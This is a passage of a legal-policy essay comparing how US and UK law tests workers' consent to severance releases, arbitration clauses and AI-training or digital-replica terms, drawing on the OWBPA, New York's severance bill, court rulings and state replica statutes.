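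New York's legislature went much further in June 2026, when it passed the New York State Senate's *No Severance Ultimatums Act* (2025). The bill covers separation agreements that require a worker to release any claims against the employer. Thompson Coburn's *New York Poised to Enact New Severance Agreement Minimum Requirements* says it would apply regardless of the worker's age or the employer's size. The employer would have to tell the worker that she may consult a lawyer, has at least 21 days to consider the agreement and may revoke it within 7 days of signing. As under the federal rules, she could sign early if the firm had not used fraud, threats or better terms to hurry her.

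| | OWBPA (federal) | New York's rule on nondisclosure terms | New York's No Severance Ultimatums Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements covered | Waivers of federal age-discrimination claims | Settlements of discrimination, harassment or retaliation claims that include a nondisclosure term | Separation agreements that release claims against the employer |
| Workers covered | Aged 40 or over, at employers with 20 or more staff | People settling such claims | Any age, any size of employer |
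| Time to consider | 21 days, or 45 in a group programme | 21 days | 21 calendar days |
| Time to revoke | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Distinctive feature | Lists of ages and job titles in group programmes | Confidentiality must be the complainant's preference | Whole agreement is void if the employer breaks the rules |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force | Passed by both houses, with no signature or veto reported |

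Governor Kathy Hochul had taken no public position on the severance bill when Thompson Coburn wrote, and it was still awaiting her signature on 2 November, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026). Two days later, 388 of the 759 bills passed that year were still pending, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). By 23 November the governor had acted on a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21, as Clark (2026) reported in *Full list*. She signed at least five of them only after lawmakers promised to amend them next year, so the severance bill could also become law and then change. Seyfarth (2026), a law firm, warned that the uncertainty over the session's bills might last until the end of December.

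The sponsors first proposed 21 business days, about a month, and later cut this to 21 calendar days, the same as the federal period. Matching periods let employers use one form for workers of every age. This suggests that the number is based more on convenience than on any finding about how long people need, and California's period of five business days suggests the same. The bill does not copy the federal rules for group layoffs, so a 35-year-old New Yorker laid off with 500 colleagues would get 21 days and no list of who stayed.

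The New York bill's penalty is broader than the federal one. When an employer violates the OWBPA, the worker gets her age claim back. Under the New York bill, the entire agreement would be "void and unenforceable", including any training clause. The bill does not mention the severance money, however, and if "void" has the meaning Breyer gave it, an employer might argue that it need not pay under an agreement that never existed. Courts would probably resist letting a firm profit from its own breach, but the bill gives them no rule for doing so.

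A training clause would get this protection only if it appeared in the same document as a release of claims. The Reddit poster's employer reportedly offered severance in return for the rights to a face and voice. The New York bill would cover that whole offer if it included a promise not to sue. It would not apply if the employer asked only for the likeness, because the bill defines a severance agreement as one that requires a release of claims. A firm could therefore put the two requests in separate documents and observe the 21 days only for the release.

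A union can bargain away the New York rules if the severance agreement comes out of a collective bargaining agreement and specifically acknowledges the rules. An individual worker cannot waive them, except by signing early. Legislators evidently thought a union could protect its members in ways a worker could not protect herself.

### The case for a checklist

The main advantage of fixed rules is that workers don't have to prove they were pressured. Suppose a manager phones a departing employee and tells her she must sign by noon the next day or lose the money. Nobody recorded the call, and he remembers it as a friendly reminder. Under ordinary contract law, she would have to prove both that her account was true and that the pressure amounted to duress, which courts rarely find in hard bargaining. Under rules like the OWBPA, the employer has to show that it gave her 21 days. If the written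 offer sets a deadline of the next day, the offer itself shows that the waiver is invalid.

Paperwork is also easy to check, which matters when a firm lays off thousands of people on the same terms, as Meta did in 2022 and 2023. A court could not study the circumstances of each signature, but it could read one standard form in an afternoon. Workers in New York can now check their own paperwork more easily. According to WilmerHale, since 8 November 2026 they have had a right to copies of their personnel records, including any waivers they signed, within five business days of a written request. The right extends to former employees, who are most likely to need it.

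Employers benefit from the certainty too. A firm that follows the list can budget for its layoffs without wondering which waivers will turn out to be invalid, and it controls most of the remaining risk, since it can avoid lying and threatening. Employers' lawyers tend to respond to new rules of this kind with instructions for complying. ELA's *New York Poised to Expand Severance Agreement Requirements* even suggests applying the New York bill's terms to any agreement still unsigned on the day the bill becomes law.

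### Where the checklist falls short

Critics can answer that a firm may follow every rule and leave the worker as dependent as before, since after 21 days she still has rent to pay and the employer still has the money. The notices may even do harm if they persuade a judge that there is nothing more to examine. Supporters usually reply that the rules are meant only to stop employers from demanding a signature on the spot, which is a particularly effective way of using their advantage, and that other laws should deal with the advantage itself. That is a fair defence of the rules as a minimum, but it gives up the claim that a signature which meets them must be voluntary. Even as a minimum, how much the rules change what people sign depends on whether workers use the time, which is an empirical question.

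The employer must advise the worker to see a lawyer but need not pay for one. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, three hours of advice would have taken about a fifth of Oubre's severance. She did consult lawyers, but many people with a few thousand dollars at stake will not. Lawyers often take discrimination cases for a share of the winnings, so a worker with a strong age claim may get an opinion for free. This works much less well for a training clause, because a lawyer who talks a client out of licensing her voice wins no damages to share. The client would have to pay by the hour, and the fee may be more than the term is worth.

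The rules also set no minimum price. One extra week's pay satisfies the OWBPA as well as one extra year's. Judges have sensible reasons not to review the amount, since they are poorly placed to say what a particular claim would have fetched, and a worker with 21 days and a list of ages has at least some means of negotiating. But a worker negotiating over an age claim can use past awards to get a rough idea of its value. Few programmers could say what two years of their keystrokes are worth to a company that builds agents, and the company has no duty to tell them. A training clause could meet every condition in the OWBPA and still transfer something valuable for almost nothing.

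The conditions also don't limit how much a firm can put in one document. The release in the Third Circuit's *John R. Wastak, Appellant v. Lehigh Valley Health Network* (2003) advised the employee to seek an attorney and gave him 21 days. It also covered claims for defamation, misrepresentation and emotional distress, and it let the winner of a later lawsuit over the release recover its legal costs from the loser. For age claims, the EEOC now forbids terms that penalise a worker like this for challenging a waiver. For other claims, a firm can still use such a term to frighten a worker who followed every step and later changed her mind.

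Finally, a checklist covers only the situations it was written for. None of these rules would have applied to the pop-up on Meta's laptops, which appeared during employment and asked nobody to release a claim. Legislators could extend the list to hiring and to requests during the job. A waiting period would probably help less in those situations, because a departing worker who lets the 21 days run out loses a payment, while an employee who does the same still works for the manager who asked.

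Even within a single separation agreement, the rules protect some claims and not others. The EEOC guide explains that the test for a knowing and voluntary waiver depends on the law under which the worker sues, and that the OWBPA's list applies only to age claims. If a firm gives a 55-year-old woman only 14 days to consider a general release, as Entergy did with Oubre, and she signs it, her age claim survives automatically, but whether her sex-discrimination claim survives depends on how a judge views the circumstances.

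## The view that courts should judge each signature on its circumstances

No federal statute sets how many days a woman of 55 must have before she signs away a sex-discrimination claim. A judge has to decide whether she understood the release and chose to sign it, based on who she is, the wording of the document and how the firm got her signature. Supporters of this approach think it suits workplace agreements generally, because employers can apply pressure in ways that nobody drafting a checklist would foresee. Fourteen days may be enough for a finance director with a lawyer but far too few for a cleaner who reads little English.

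### The "voluntary and knowing" standard

The standard goes back to *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver Company*, a 1974 Supreme Court case. The company had dismissed Harrell Alexander, a Black drill operator, saying he produced too many defective parts. His union took the dismissal to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, and lost. He then sued for race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The justices unanimously allowed the suit to proceed. In a footnote, they added that an employee could give up a Title VII claim in a settlement, but that a court would first have to find his consent "voluntary and knowing". Alexander had signed no settlement, so they did not need to explain how a court should decide whether consent met that standard.

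Lower courts filled the gap with lists of factors. In *Torrez v. Public Service Company of New Mexico* (1990), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used seven:

- how clear and specific the release was
- the worker's education and business experience
- how long he had to think about it
- whether he knew, or should have known, what rights he had
- whether anyone encouraged him to see a lawyer, or he saw one anyway
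- whether he had a chance to negotiate
- whether the payment exceeded what the firm already owed him

The Second Circuit had used a similar list a year earlier in *Bormann v. AT&T Communications*. No single factor is decisive, so lawyers call this a totality-of-the-circumstances test.

Torrez was allowed to continue his case. His release was in plain English but did not mention discrimination, and the judges thought a man with a high-school education might not have realised it covered such a claim. The former AT&T employees in *Bormann* lost. The factors overlap a good deal with the conditions in the OWBPA, but under *Torrez* a short deadline is only one factor against the employer, and a visit to a lawyer may outweigh it.

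### Courts that apply ordinary contract rules

The Eighth Circuit in *Lancaster v. Buerkle Buick Honda* (1987) and the Fourth Circuit in *O'Shea v. Commercial Credit* (1991) treated releases of discrimination claims like any other contract. Under this approach, a worker who signs a release is bound by it if its words cover the claim and she received something in return, unless she proves a recognised defence such as fraud or duress. Both cases concerned age claims, for which the OWBPA has since replaced this test, but courts still disagree about other kinds of discrimination.

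The best reason for the contract approach is that a firm will offer less for a release if it cannot tell whether the release will hold, so workers who would have been glad to settle lose money. But ordinary contract law is hard on someone like Torrez, because it usually binds people who sign clear words even if they misunderstood or never read them. In practice the two approaches are often closer than they sound. In *Adams v. Philip Morris* (1995), for example, the Sixth Circuit said that it applied ordinary contract principles and then considered the worker's background, the time allowed and the clarity of the document.

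A training clause does not waive any discrimination claims, so an American judge would probably apply state contract law to it, even in a circuit that follows *Torrez*. If a separation agreement contained both the clause and a release, the judge could apply the stricter *Torrez* test to the release and ordinary contract rules to the clause. Anyone who wants courts to examine all the circumstances of consent to AI training is therefore asking them to extend *Torrez*. Until they do, workers have to rely on the general defences in contract law.

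### Why needing the money is usually not duress

Duress means that a threat forced someone to sign. According to *Severance Agreements in California* (Smith, 2026), the threat usually has to be unlawful. An employer that lays a worker off and offers four weeks' pay for her signature threatens only to keep money it does not owe her. Even if she has rent due and no savings, the firm may attach conditions to its offer, because it is free to make no offer.

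Judge Richard Posner explained the reasoning in *Selmer Company v. Blakeslee-Midwest* (1983), a dispute between two construction firms. A subcontractor short of cash had accepted $67,000 for a claim it valued at about $120,000, and later said it had signed under duress. Posner held that financial difficulty alone could not undo a settlement. If it could, nobody could safely settle with people who needed money, who often have the most to gain from a quick payment.

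That argument works better for construction firms than for someone the employer has just dismissed. According to Posner, the company in *Selmer* had not caused the other side's money troubles. A firm that lays someone off plainly does cause hers, but at-will employment entitles it to do so. The same rule applies when a manager tells a current employee to sign a training clause or leave. Because the threatened dismissal is lawful, it can fall short of duress even if she would lose her home.

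A worker has a much better case for challenging her consent if the employer holds back something it owes her. Smith notes that California law requires a firm to pay earned wages whether or not the worker accepts a severance agreement. A manager who refused to release a final pay cheque until an employee licensed her voice would therefore be making an unlawful threat.

### Undue influence and unconscionability

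Undue influence covers pressure that involves no unlawful threat. The leading California case, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), defined it, in a passage Smith quotes, as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. After he had been awake for about forty hours, his superintendent and principal came to his flat, told him there was no time to see a lawyer, and warned that the district would dismiss him and publicise the matter if he did not resign at once. He resigned, and the charges were later dropped.

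The appeals court found no duress, because the district had a legal right to begin dismissal proceedings, but it let him try to prove undue influence. It listed typical signs, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, several people pressing one person, and claims that there is no time to get advice. Such signs might well be present if a manager and a lawyer cornered a newly dismissed employee with a likeness licence, but would not be if the employee received it by email with a three-week deadline.

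Workers most often challenge standard forms as unconscionable. The California Court of Appeal (2016) described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" together with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. Judges call the lack of choice procedural unconscionability, which includes oppression and surprise, and the harsh terms substantive unconscionability. A worker must show some of both, but needs less of one when there is more of the other.

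Courts distinguish quite strictly between an unfair signing and unfair terms. In *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan* (2026), a job applicant had signed a barely legible arbitration form among many other documents, according to CalChamber's *Supreme Court Clarifies Rules Around Illegible Arbitration Agreements*. GMSR's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc* reports that the California Supreme Court held that tiny print generally does not make the terms themselves unfair. But the court reversed the ruling for the employer, partly because the lower court had relied on a presumption in favour of arbitration to approve the terms without deciding how unfair the signing was.

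If courts treat a training clause the same way, a standard form that staff cannot negotiate would involve a little procedural unfairness, and the result would depend on the terms. A clause covering ordinary work emails would be hard to call one-sided, because the firm already owns them. A clause granting a perpetual, royalty-free licence to a worker's face, in return for only her existing job, would be much easier to challenge.

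A judge who finds an unfair term must also decide whether to strike out the whole agreement or sever the term, which means removing it and enforcing the rest. National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Says Severing Unconscionable Terms From Arbitration Agreements* (2024) reports that California courts may sever only if the unfair terms are secondary to the agreement, removing them cures the problem, and doing so is fair. The fairness condition matters because routine severing would encourage companies to overreach. A company could claim all of a worker's data for any purpose and, at worst, be held to the clause it should have written.

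### The Tata Consultancy Services ruling

Most of the recent rulings on whether a worker's signature binds her concern arbitration clauses. They are an imperfect guide to AI training clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act stops states from treating arbitration clauses more harshly than other contracts, and no similar statute protects training clauses. But the rulings show how judges handle evidence about the time a worker had to read a contract, the language it was written in, and the pressure on her to sign.

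Rockwell Malave, an engagement manager in New Jersey, was the TCS employee who signed his severance deal within a week. Santiago reported that the company dismissed him in September 2023 and two days later emailed him an offer of four weeks' pay if he released his claims and agreed to arbitrate any dispute. TCS urged him to read the document closely, told him he could get legal advice, and gave him 21 days to decide. After signing, he asked for the money to go into his salary account. By November he had sued on behalf of a group of former employees, claiming that TCS had not given the notice and severance that New Jersey requires in mass layoffs.

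Malave argued that the clause never told him plainly that he was giving up his right to a court or a jury. Midpage's *Malave v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (2025) reports that the trial judge agreed, relying on New Jersey precedents that require a clear warning, and refused to apply New York law even though the contract specified it.

On 1 December 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the decision. It found no real conflict between the two states' laws, so it did not need to choose between them. The section was headed "Dispute Resolution", promised "binding arbitration" and listed the few disputes that could still go to court, which made clear that the rest could not. The judges also gave weight to the circumstances, in which a professional was offered severance, had three weeks to consider it and was invited to seek advice.

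The ruling settles only who will hear the case. The court did not decide whether TCS owed Malave anything or whether his release ended the claim. New Jersey lets workers waive this statutory severance only with approval from the state labor commissioner or a court, so he may still have an argument before the arbitrator. The judges also did not have to consider whether Malave, two days after losing his job, felt able to refuse four weeks' pay. They treated the 21 days as evidence that the offer was fair, and it did not help him that he used only about a third of them.

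### *Salazar v. CN Motor Company*

Luis Salazar signed an arbitration agreement when he applied for a job with CN Motor, and later brought a class action over his wages and hours. He said he had felt pressured to sign with little time to read, that the documents were in English though he preferred Spanish, and that the text was small and dense. The trial judge believed him, found a moderate to high degree of procedural unfairness, and threw out the whole agreement.

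The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 19 October 2026 and published its opinion in November, making it precedent. Anderson, Bjork and Maatman explain in *California Court Of Appeal Severs Overbroad And One-Sided Terms* that the court found only a low degree of procedural unconscionability. The time pressure Salazar described concerned papers he signed after the arbitration agreement. He had no evidence that he told the company he had trouble with English or asked for a translation, and he had signed the agreement two weeks before starting work. The agreement was in 11-point type, with warnings in capitals at the beginning and end.

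The judges objected much more strongly to the terms, which they called highly unconscionable. Salazar had agreed to arbitrate disputes "of any nature", including some unrelated to his job, with people including the company's lawyers and contractors. To begin a case, he had to deliver a letter by hand to two managers, while the company could send him one. The judges struck out the offending words and enforced the rest. They did not decide whether CN Motor had underpaid him, and they left the trial court to consider his challenge to the ban on class actions.

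The court held that Salazar had not shown that the company knew about the limited English, not that limited English is irrelevant. In *Carmona v. Lincoln Millennium Car Wash* (2014), another California appeals court refused to enforce an agreement that the employer had not fully translated for its Spanish-speaking staff, as the California Workplace Law Blog reports. An employer that translates part of a contract evidently knows that its workers need a translation. But a general rule that workers must speak up is hard on applicants, because someone who wants the job has good reason not to tell the manager that he cannot follow the paperwork.

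### What judges can see that a checklist misses

The case for judging circumstances is strongest when the pressure on workers does not appear in the document they sign. The form that xAI employees signed to license their likenesses was clear enough, but a later notice called the recordings a job requirement. A checklist about deadlines and plain language would not cover that notice, but a judge could treat it as the most important fact in the case.

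Judges can also apply the approach at hiring, during the job and at the end of it, without waiting for legislators to write a rule for each. They can apply it to new technology too. If a call-centre worker agreed in 2019 that her employer could use her recorded voice "for training", a judge could ask whether anyone in her position would have understood this to include training a machine to answer calls in her voice. Under *Torrez*, courts already consider what the worker knew or should have known.

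But the usual factors mainly concern understanding, and none of the seven in *Torrez* directly concerns what the worker would have lost by refusing. Judges may consider that loss, since they can look at all the circumstances, but they will usually find that a well-educated employee with a clear document and a month to read it signed voluntarily, even if she had no realistic way to refuse. For someone worried about power asymmetry, this is a serious gap in the test.

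Judges also see only what the parties can prove, and the employer keeps most of the records. In *Palacios v. RDO Equipment* (October 2026), a federal judge in Washington state held a parts specialist to an arbitration clause because the company's system showed that he had ticked a box accepting it. He said he did not remember doing so. His lawyers argued that he was too unsophisticated to understand the part of the clause letting the arbitrator decide which disputes it covered. According to Anderson and colleagues' law firm, Duane Morris, the judge refused to presume this from his job or pay. Defenders of this view can answer that his lawyers should have offered evidence about his schooling and experience. That is fair, but it means that a worker needs a capable lawyer before a judge will consider how vulnerable he is.

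### Cost, delay and unpredictability

Malave sued in November 2023. Three years later, the courts have decided where he should bring his claim but not whether he is right. A worker who disputes a training clause could wait just as long, and by then the firm would have trained the model and perhaps sold it.

The results are also hard to predict. In *Stoker v. Blue Origin, LLC* (April 2026), the California Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to enforce an arbitration agreement that the space company Blue Origin had given an employee. Slater writes in *All Means All* that the judges saw only modest procedural unfairness in the agreement's take-it-or-leave-it form, but found four defects in its terms, including overly broad coverage. The case is very close to *Salazar*, which the same appellate district decided six months later, yet Salazar has to arbitrate and Stoker does not. In *Ronderos v. USF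 Reddaway, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also let a trial judge discard a whole agreement instead of removing only the defective terms.

It is also hard to predict whether a court will treat silence as agreement, which matters for any firm tempted to make AI training the default and let staff opt out. In March 2026 the Third Circuit (2026) reversed a trial judge and sent a Macy's employee to arbitration. The company's opt-out scheme bound him without a signature, according to Human Resources Director's *Macy's wins court battle to enforce employee arbitration program*. But a year earlier the same court had considered the case of a CVS employee who completed a training module on an arbitration agreement and did not opt out (The Employer Handbook, *Is Your Arbitration Policy Actually Enforceable*). It sent her case back for the trial judge to decide whether there was an agreement (National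 Law Review, *The Third Circuit Orders Another Review in Cornelius v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc*). The Macy's opinion is not binding precedent, so it does not settle the matter for other employers.

These rulings probably exaggerate the disorder, since law firms write about reversals and most signatures never reach a court. Defenders also say that some uncertainty is useful, because a firm that doesn't know whether a court will enforce its clause has a reason to write a fair one. Some of the advice employers receive supports this. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *California Court Rejects Overbroad Employment Arbitration Pact*, tells them to limit arbitration agreements to employment disputes and make the duties mutual. But fear of litigation works only if workers sue, and a firm has less to fear if it expects judges to strike only the unfair parts of its clause. Santiago (2026), in *VXI Global Solutions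 loses bid to enforce ‘lifetime’ arbitration clause*, reports on a company that could not enforce a clause with no expiry date in a 100-page packet, but most people handed a packet like that will assume that the clause binds them.

Judging each signature separately also makes it harder for workers to sue as a group. If validity depends on each person's education, experience and advice, an employer can argue that a court must hear thousands of cases one at a time. But many of the facts are shared. Every Meta employee who saw the MCI pop-up received the same request from the same company, with no way to decline, and a judge could rule on that once. This would be a sensible way to handle a standard form, though it gives up much of the attention to individuals that was the reason for judging circumstances. It would not help Meta's staff much either, because their arbitration agreements require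 them to bring their claims one by one.

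## The view that workers need an independent adviser

A worker usually needs a good lawyer to persuade a judge to set aside an agreement she signed, and the lawyer could often have helped her more before she signed. Some lawmakers have therefore made an agreement binding on a worker only if someone independent of the firm has advised her on it. The written recommendation to see a lawyer that the OWBPA requires would not satisfy such a rule, because the worker must actually receive advice.

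In Rockwell Malave's case against Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Third Circuit counted it in the company's favour that TCS had told him he could get legal advice. In Britain, if a departing manager were told the same thing but signed without getting advice, his promise not to claim unfair dismissal would not be binding.

Since 1993, Britain has required workers to get independent advice before they release employment claims. California, New York and Illinois have a looser version of this rule for contracts that let a firm make an AI copy of someone's face or voice.

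### The British conditions

In Britain, the default rule under section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* is that a term is void so far as it would limit a worker's rights under the act or stop her from taking a claim under it to an employment tribunal, the specialist court for workplace disputes. The rule covers ordinary arbitration clauses too, so British firms cannot use them to keep such claims out of the tribunal, as American firms often use them to keep claims out of court.

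The ban has two main exceptions. A conciliation officer from Acas, the public body that helps to resolve workplace disputes, can help the two sides settle. Otherwise the firm needs a settlement agreement that meets six conditions. The agreement must be in writing. It must relate to the particular proceedings, so a general promise never to sue is not enough. The worker must have received advice on its "terms and effect", especially on how it affects her ability to go to a tribunal. The adviser must have insurance or an equivalent indemnity when giving the advice, to cover any loss that bad advice causes her. The agreement must name the adviser and state that it meets the conditions.

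The adviser can be a lawyer, someone an independent trade union has certified in writing as competent, or a certified adviser at an advice centre who does not charge the worker. The adviser cannot work for the employer or act for it in the matter. This rule does not exclude a solicitor who acts for the employer on other business, although professional rules on conflicts of interest might.

Parliament did not require the adviser to say whether the deal is good. The Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed this in *McWilliam v Glasgow City Council* (2011), a case about equal pay settlements. An adviser can therefore meet the standard by explaining accurately what a worker is about to give up, even without knowing what it is worth.

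The time limit is less strict than the American one. Acas' *Settlement agreements* (2021) explains that tribunals take its statutory code of practice into account, and the code recommends giving workers at least ten calendar days to consider an offer. Allowing only three days does not by itself invalidate the agreement. But HSF Kramer's *UK termination final version of Acas code on settlement agreement discussions* (2013) notes that the code treats too little time as undue pressure, and in some situations a worker can then use the settlement talks as evidence at a tribunal.

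Acas also says employers should consider paying for the advice, though they do not have to. Most British employers contribute, often a few hundred pounds, because they cannot get a release without naming an adviser. American employers have much less reason to pay, since outside a few statutes a release can be valid even if the worker never sees a lawyer.

A training clause in a British settlement agreement would be one of its terms, so the adviser should presumably explain it to the worker. But section 203 voids a term only "in so far as" it restricts the worker's rights or claims under the act. If she signed without advice, she could still go to the tribunal, but the firm might be able to keep its permission to train on her voice. The advice rule would not apply if a firm put a training clause to its current staff without asking them to give up any claims.

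### *Bathgate v Technip*

The condition about "the particular proceedings" seems to limit a settlement to disputes that already exist. A Scottish case has largely removed that limit.

Charles Bathgate was a chief officer on ships for nearly twenty years, according to the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Charles Bathgate v TECHNIP UK Limited & others* (2023). He took voluntary redundancy from the energy group Technip and signed a settlement agreement that provided for a possible additional payment. In March 2017 Technip decided it did not have to make this payment to people who, like him, were over 60 when they left. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that he claimed age discrimination that June, and that Technip replied that he had already settled the claim. The tribunal accepted Technip's argument, but Bathgate won at the appeal tribunal.

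In 2023 the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, ruled for Technip. The worker's claim came under the Equality Act, whose conditions for a settlement closely match those of section 203. In a passage quoted in Littleton Chambers' *Settling future claims*, the judges said that an agreement relates to the particular complaint if its words cover that complaint. A worker could therefore settle a claim that did not yet exist, if the agreement clearly identified the type of claim and plainly extended to future ones. A blanket surrender of all tribunal rights would still be invalid.

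In Parklane Plowden's *Bathgate v Technip*, Dominic Bayne, who represented Bathgate in the two tribunals, criticises the ruling. He points out that the minister who introduced the rules told the House of Lords they were meant for complaints that had already arisen. He warns that an unscrupulous employer could now ask a current employee to sign away rights in advance, in return for some payment and after advice from an insured lawyer. The ruling does not bind courts in England and Wales, but Bayne expects them to follow it unless the Court of Appeal disagrees.

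The result can be reasonably defended, since both sides knew about the possible payment when they signed. Littleton Chambers advises workers awaiting a bonus decision to exclude the bonus expressly from the settlement, and a careful adviser might have done that for Bathgate. But an adviser can only exclude what he thinks of, and it is a lot to expect him to foresee that the firm would refuse the money because of his client's age. Similarly, someone advising on a training clause in 2026 would have to guess what firms will be able to do with a recorded voice in 2036.

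### California's rule on digital replicas

Actors went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared that studios would replace them with AI copies. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, then sponsored a California bill, AB 2602. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) gives an example of the contracts the bill targeted, one that let a producer use an actor's real or simulated voice "throughout the universe and in perpetuity". The committee thought non-union performers, who may have no agent, were especially at risk.

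The bill became section 927 of the state's Labor Code. It applies to any agreement for personal or professional services, so it can protect corporate trainers and call-centre workers as well as actors. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a term is unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would replace work done in person, the contract is vague about how the replica will be used, and the person had no lawyer or union of the kind the section requires.

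The lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for her, and the commercial terms must appear clearly and conspicuously in a document that she signs or initials. This is stricter than the British rule, under which one phone call from a lawyer explaining the contract could be enough. The union must represent workers who do the kind of work in question, and its collective agreement must expressly address digital replicas.

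A term fails only if it has all three defects, so a firm can save it by fixing one. Lopez, Kelley and Mantrala make this point about New York's version, which has the same structure, in *New York's Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*. If a contract specifies that an employer will use a trainer's face in new safety videos for its own staff, the term can be enforceable even though she never spoke to a lawyer. The Assembly committee's analysis said that even specific terms would need representation, but under the draft it analysed, a term already failed only if every defect was present. A lawyer's involvement can also save a very vague term, even one that covers the whole universe. Vagueness is also excused when the use fits the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording.

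California has a stricter rule about where employees can sue, which employers can't avoid by drafting the contract precisely. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) describes Labor Code section 925, which stops employers from making people who live and work in the state bring their claims elsewhere, unless a lawyer represented them when they agreed to it.

Two phrases in section 927 could also cause trouble for departing workers, such as the Reddit poster. A firm might argue that a separation agreement ends a person's services and so is not an agreement "for the performance" of them. It might also argue that a dismissed worker would not "otherwise have performed" any more work. A judge could answer that the replica is doing the worker's old job, which is what the lawmakers were worried about. I doubt a firm would be comfortable relying on either argument, but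 the text leaves room for both.

### New York, Illinois and the changes in 2026

The New York and Illinois laws follow the same plan. The statutes (New York State Senate, *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*; Illinois General Assembly, *815 ILCS 550/10*) differ mainly in their dates, the paperwork they require from a lawyer, and how lifelike the copy has to be. The table takes its dates for California and New York from Miller, Trowell and Vallens (2025), *Lights, Camera, Legislation*.

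| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law reaches | New performances fixed from 2025, even under older contracts | Contracts that the parties sign or modify from 2025 | New performances fixed from 2026 |
| Where the terms must appear if a lawyer negotiated them | Clearly and conspicuously, in a document the person signs or initials | Clearly and conspicuously, in a contract the person separately signs or initials, or a separate signed document | In a written agreement |
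| What counts as a replica | Highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person | So close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice or likeness | So realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the person performed |

The main change of 2026 was in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's original law, *Public Act 103-0830*, covered agreements made after 9 August 2024 and had no exception for vague terms that were consistent with the rest of the contract. Its amendment, *Public Act 104-0282*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It added that exception and limited the rule to new performances. These changes bring Illinois law close to California's and leave Illinois workers with somewhat less protection.

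Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe a related bill that extends two existing laws on impersonation to digital replicas. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists an update of this kind among the measures he signed on 30 September. In Congress, a Senate committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act in June, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The act would give everyone a federal right to control AI copies of their voice and appearance.

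### What the replica laws leave out

The three state laws do not cover code, emails or keystrokes, even when a model trained on them replaces the worker who produced them. The laws may not protect voices well either, because a synthetic voice trained on the calls of a thousand agents would not be a replica of anyone if it did not sound like any particular agent.

The first draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) also covered terms that let a firm use someone's voice and likeness to train generative AI, but lawmakers had removed that part by the committee hearing in April 2024. An American court drew a similar line in copyright law in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, where two voice actors sued a company that sells AI voices. Prindle's *Can Companies Use My Likeness for AI Applications?* reports that the judge let them pursue copyright claims over direct use of their recordings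 but not over training.

A 2026 California bill addressed AI training on employees' data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027 (Ward)* (2026) warned that employers could turn workers' keystrokes and communications into training data for systems that replace them. The bill passed two committees, then stalled in a third on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026). None of the worker protections the governor announced in September covers training on employees' data.

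In Britain, the MP Chi Onwurah has proposed a wider definition. Her bill, described in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, would require explicit consent for a "digital twin", which could simulate a person's knowledge and cognitive performance as well as their looks. An agent trained on one engineer's screen recordings might count. The procedure she used rarely produces legislation, and the bill relies on consent alone, with no adviser.

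### Whether advice is enough

Critics of the adviser rule can object that the employer's contribution buys too little advice. A contribution of £400 pays for perhaps an hour or two of a solicitor's time, enough to read the agreement, explain it and sign a certificate. Negotiating a better deal takes longer, and the worker may have to pay for that herself. A solicitor who gets much of his work through employers' referrals also has some reason to avoid antagonising employers.

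A short meeting can still be valuable. A solicitor who sees these agreements every week knows what other firms pay and which terms are unusual, and may notice that the worker has a claim worth far more than the offer. If the solicitor is careless, his insurance can compensate the worker. Solicitors know less about training clauses, which have no established price, but they would learn from practice. Lathrop GPM already advises companies to price AI rights separately from ordinary fees, and a worker's lawyer could ask for the same.

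Advice also doesn't give a worker another job to go to if she refuses. Suppose a lawyer had advised a Meta engineer in California about the pop-up on her laptop. He would probably have told her that the company could dismiss her for refusing, which she had most likely guessed. In Britain, advice might help an established employee more, because she could learn that such a dismissal might be unfair and that she could claim compensation. Advice is more useful to workers who have rights to learn about. Supporters can fairly say that their rule is meant to make sure workers understand what they sign, and that lawmakers have to deal with the fear of dismissal in some other way, but this means that advice alone can't make consent voluntary.

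The last difficulty is cost. At an assumed $500 each, advice for the 7,511 people to whom Meta offered separation agreements in 2022 and 2023 would have cost about $3.8 million, which is small beside the severance pay. Advice for all of the roughly 80,000 people Meta employed in April 2026 would have cost about $40 million, and every lawyer would have read the same few paragraphs. Supporters might reply that a firm unwilling to spend $500 on a person's informed agreement cannot value it very highly. That argument works for a licence to someone's face, which the firm cannot get without asking, but it is weak for emails and code, because an American employer that already owns them could avoid the expense by not asking for consent.

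Sharing an adviser would cut the cost. The British act already allows a certified union official to advise, and one solicitor could explain the same clause to a hundred colleagues in an afternoon. A solicitor who thought the clause was bad could tell them all, though each would still have to decide alone whether to sign.

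## The view that individual consent at work is rarely free

An adviser can explain a training clause to a worker but cannot make it safe for her to refuse. For this reason, EU privacy regulators tell employers not to rely on consent for most uses of staff data. They think a signature from someone who depends on the firm for her wages proves very little, however clear the form and however long she had to read it, so other rules should decide what the firm may do with her data. American wage law rests on a similar idea, and a bill in Washington State would apply it to the sale of workers' emails.

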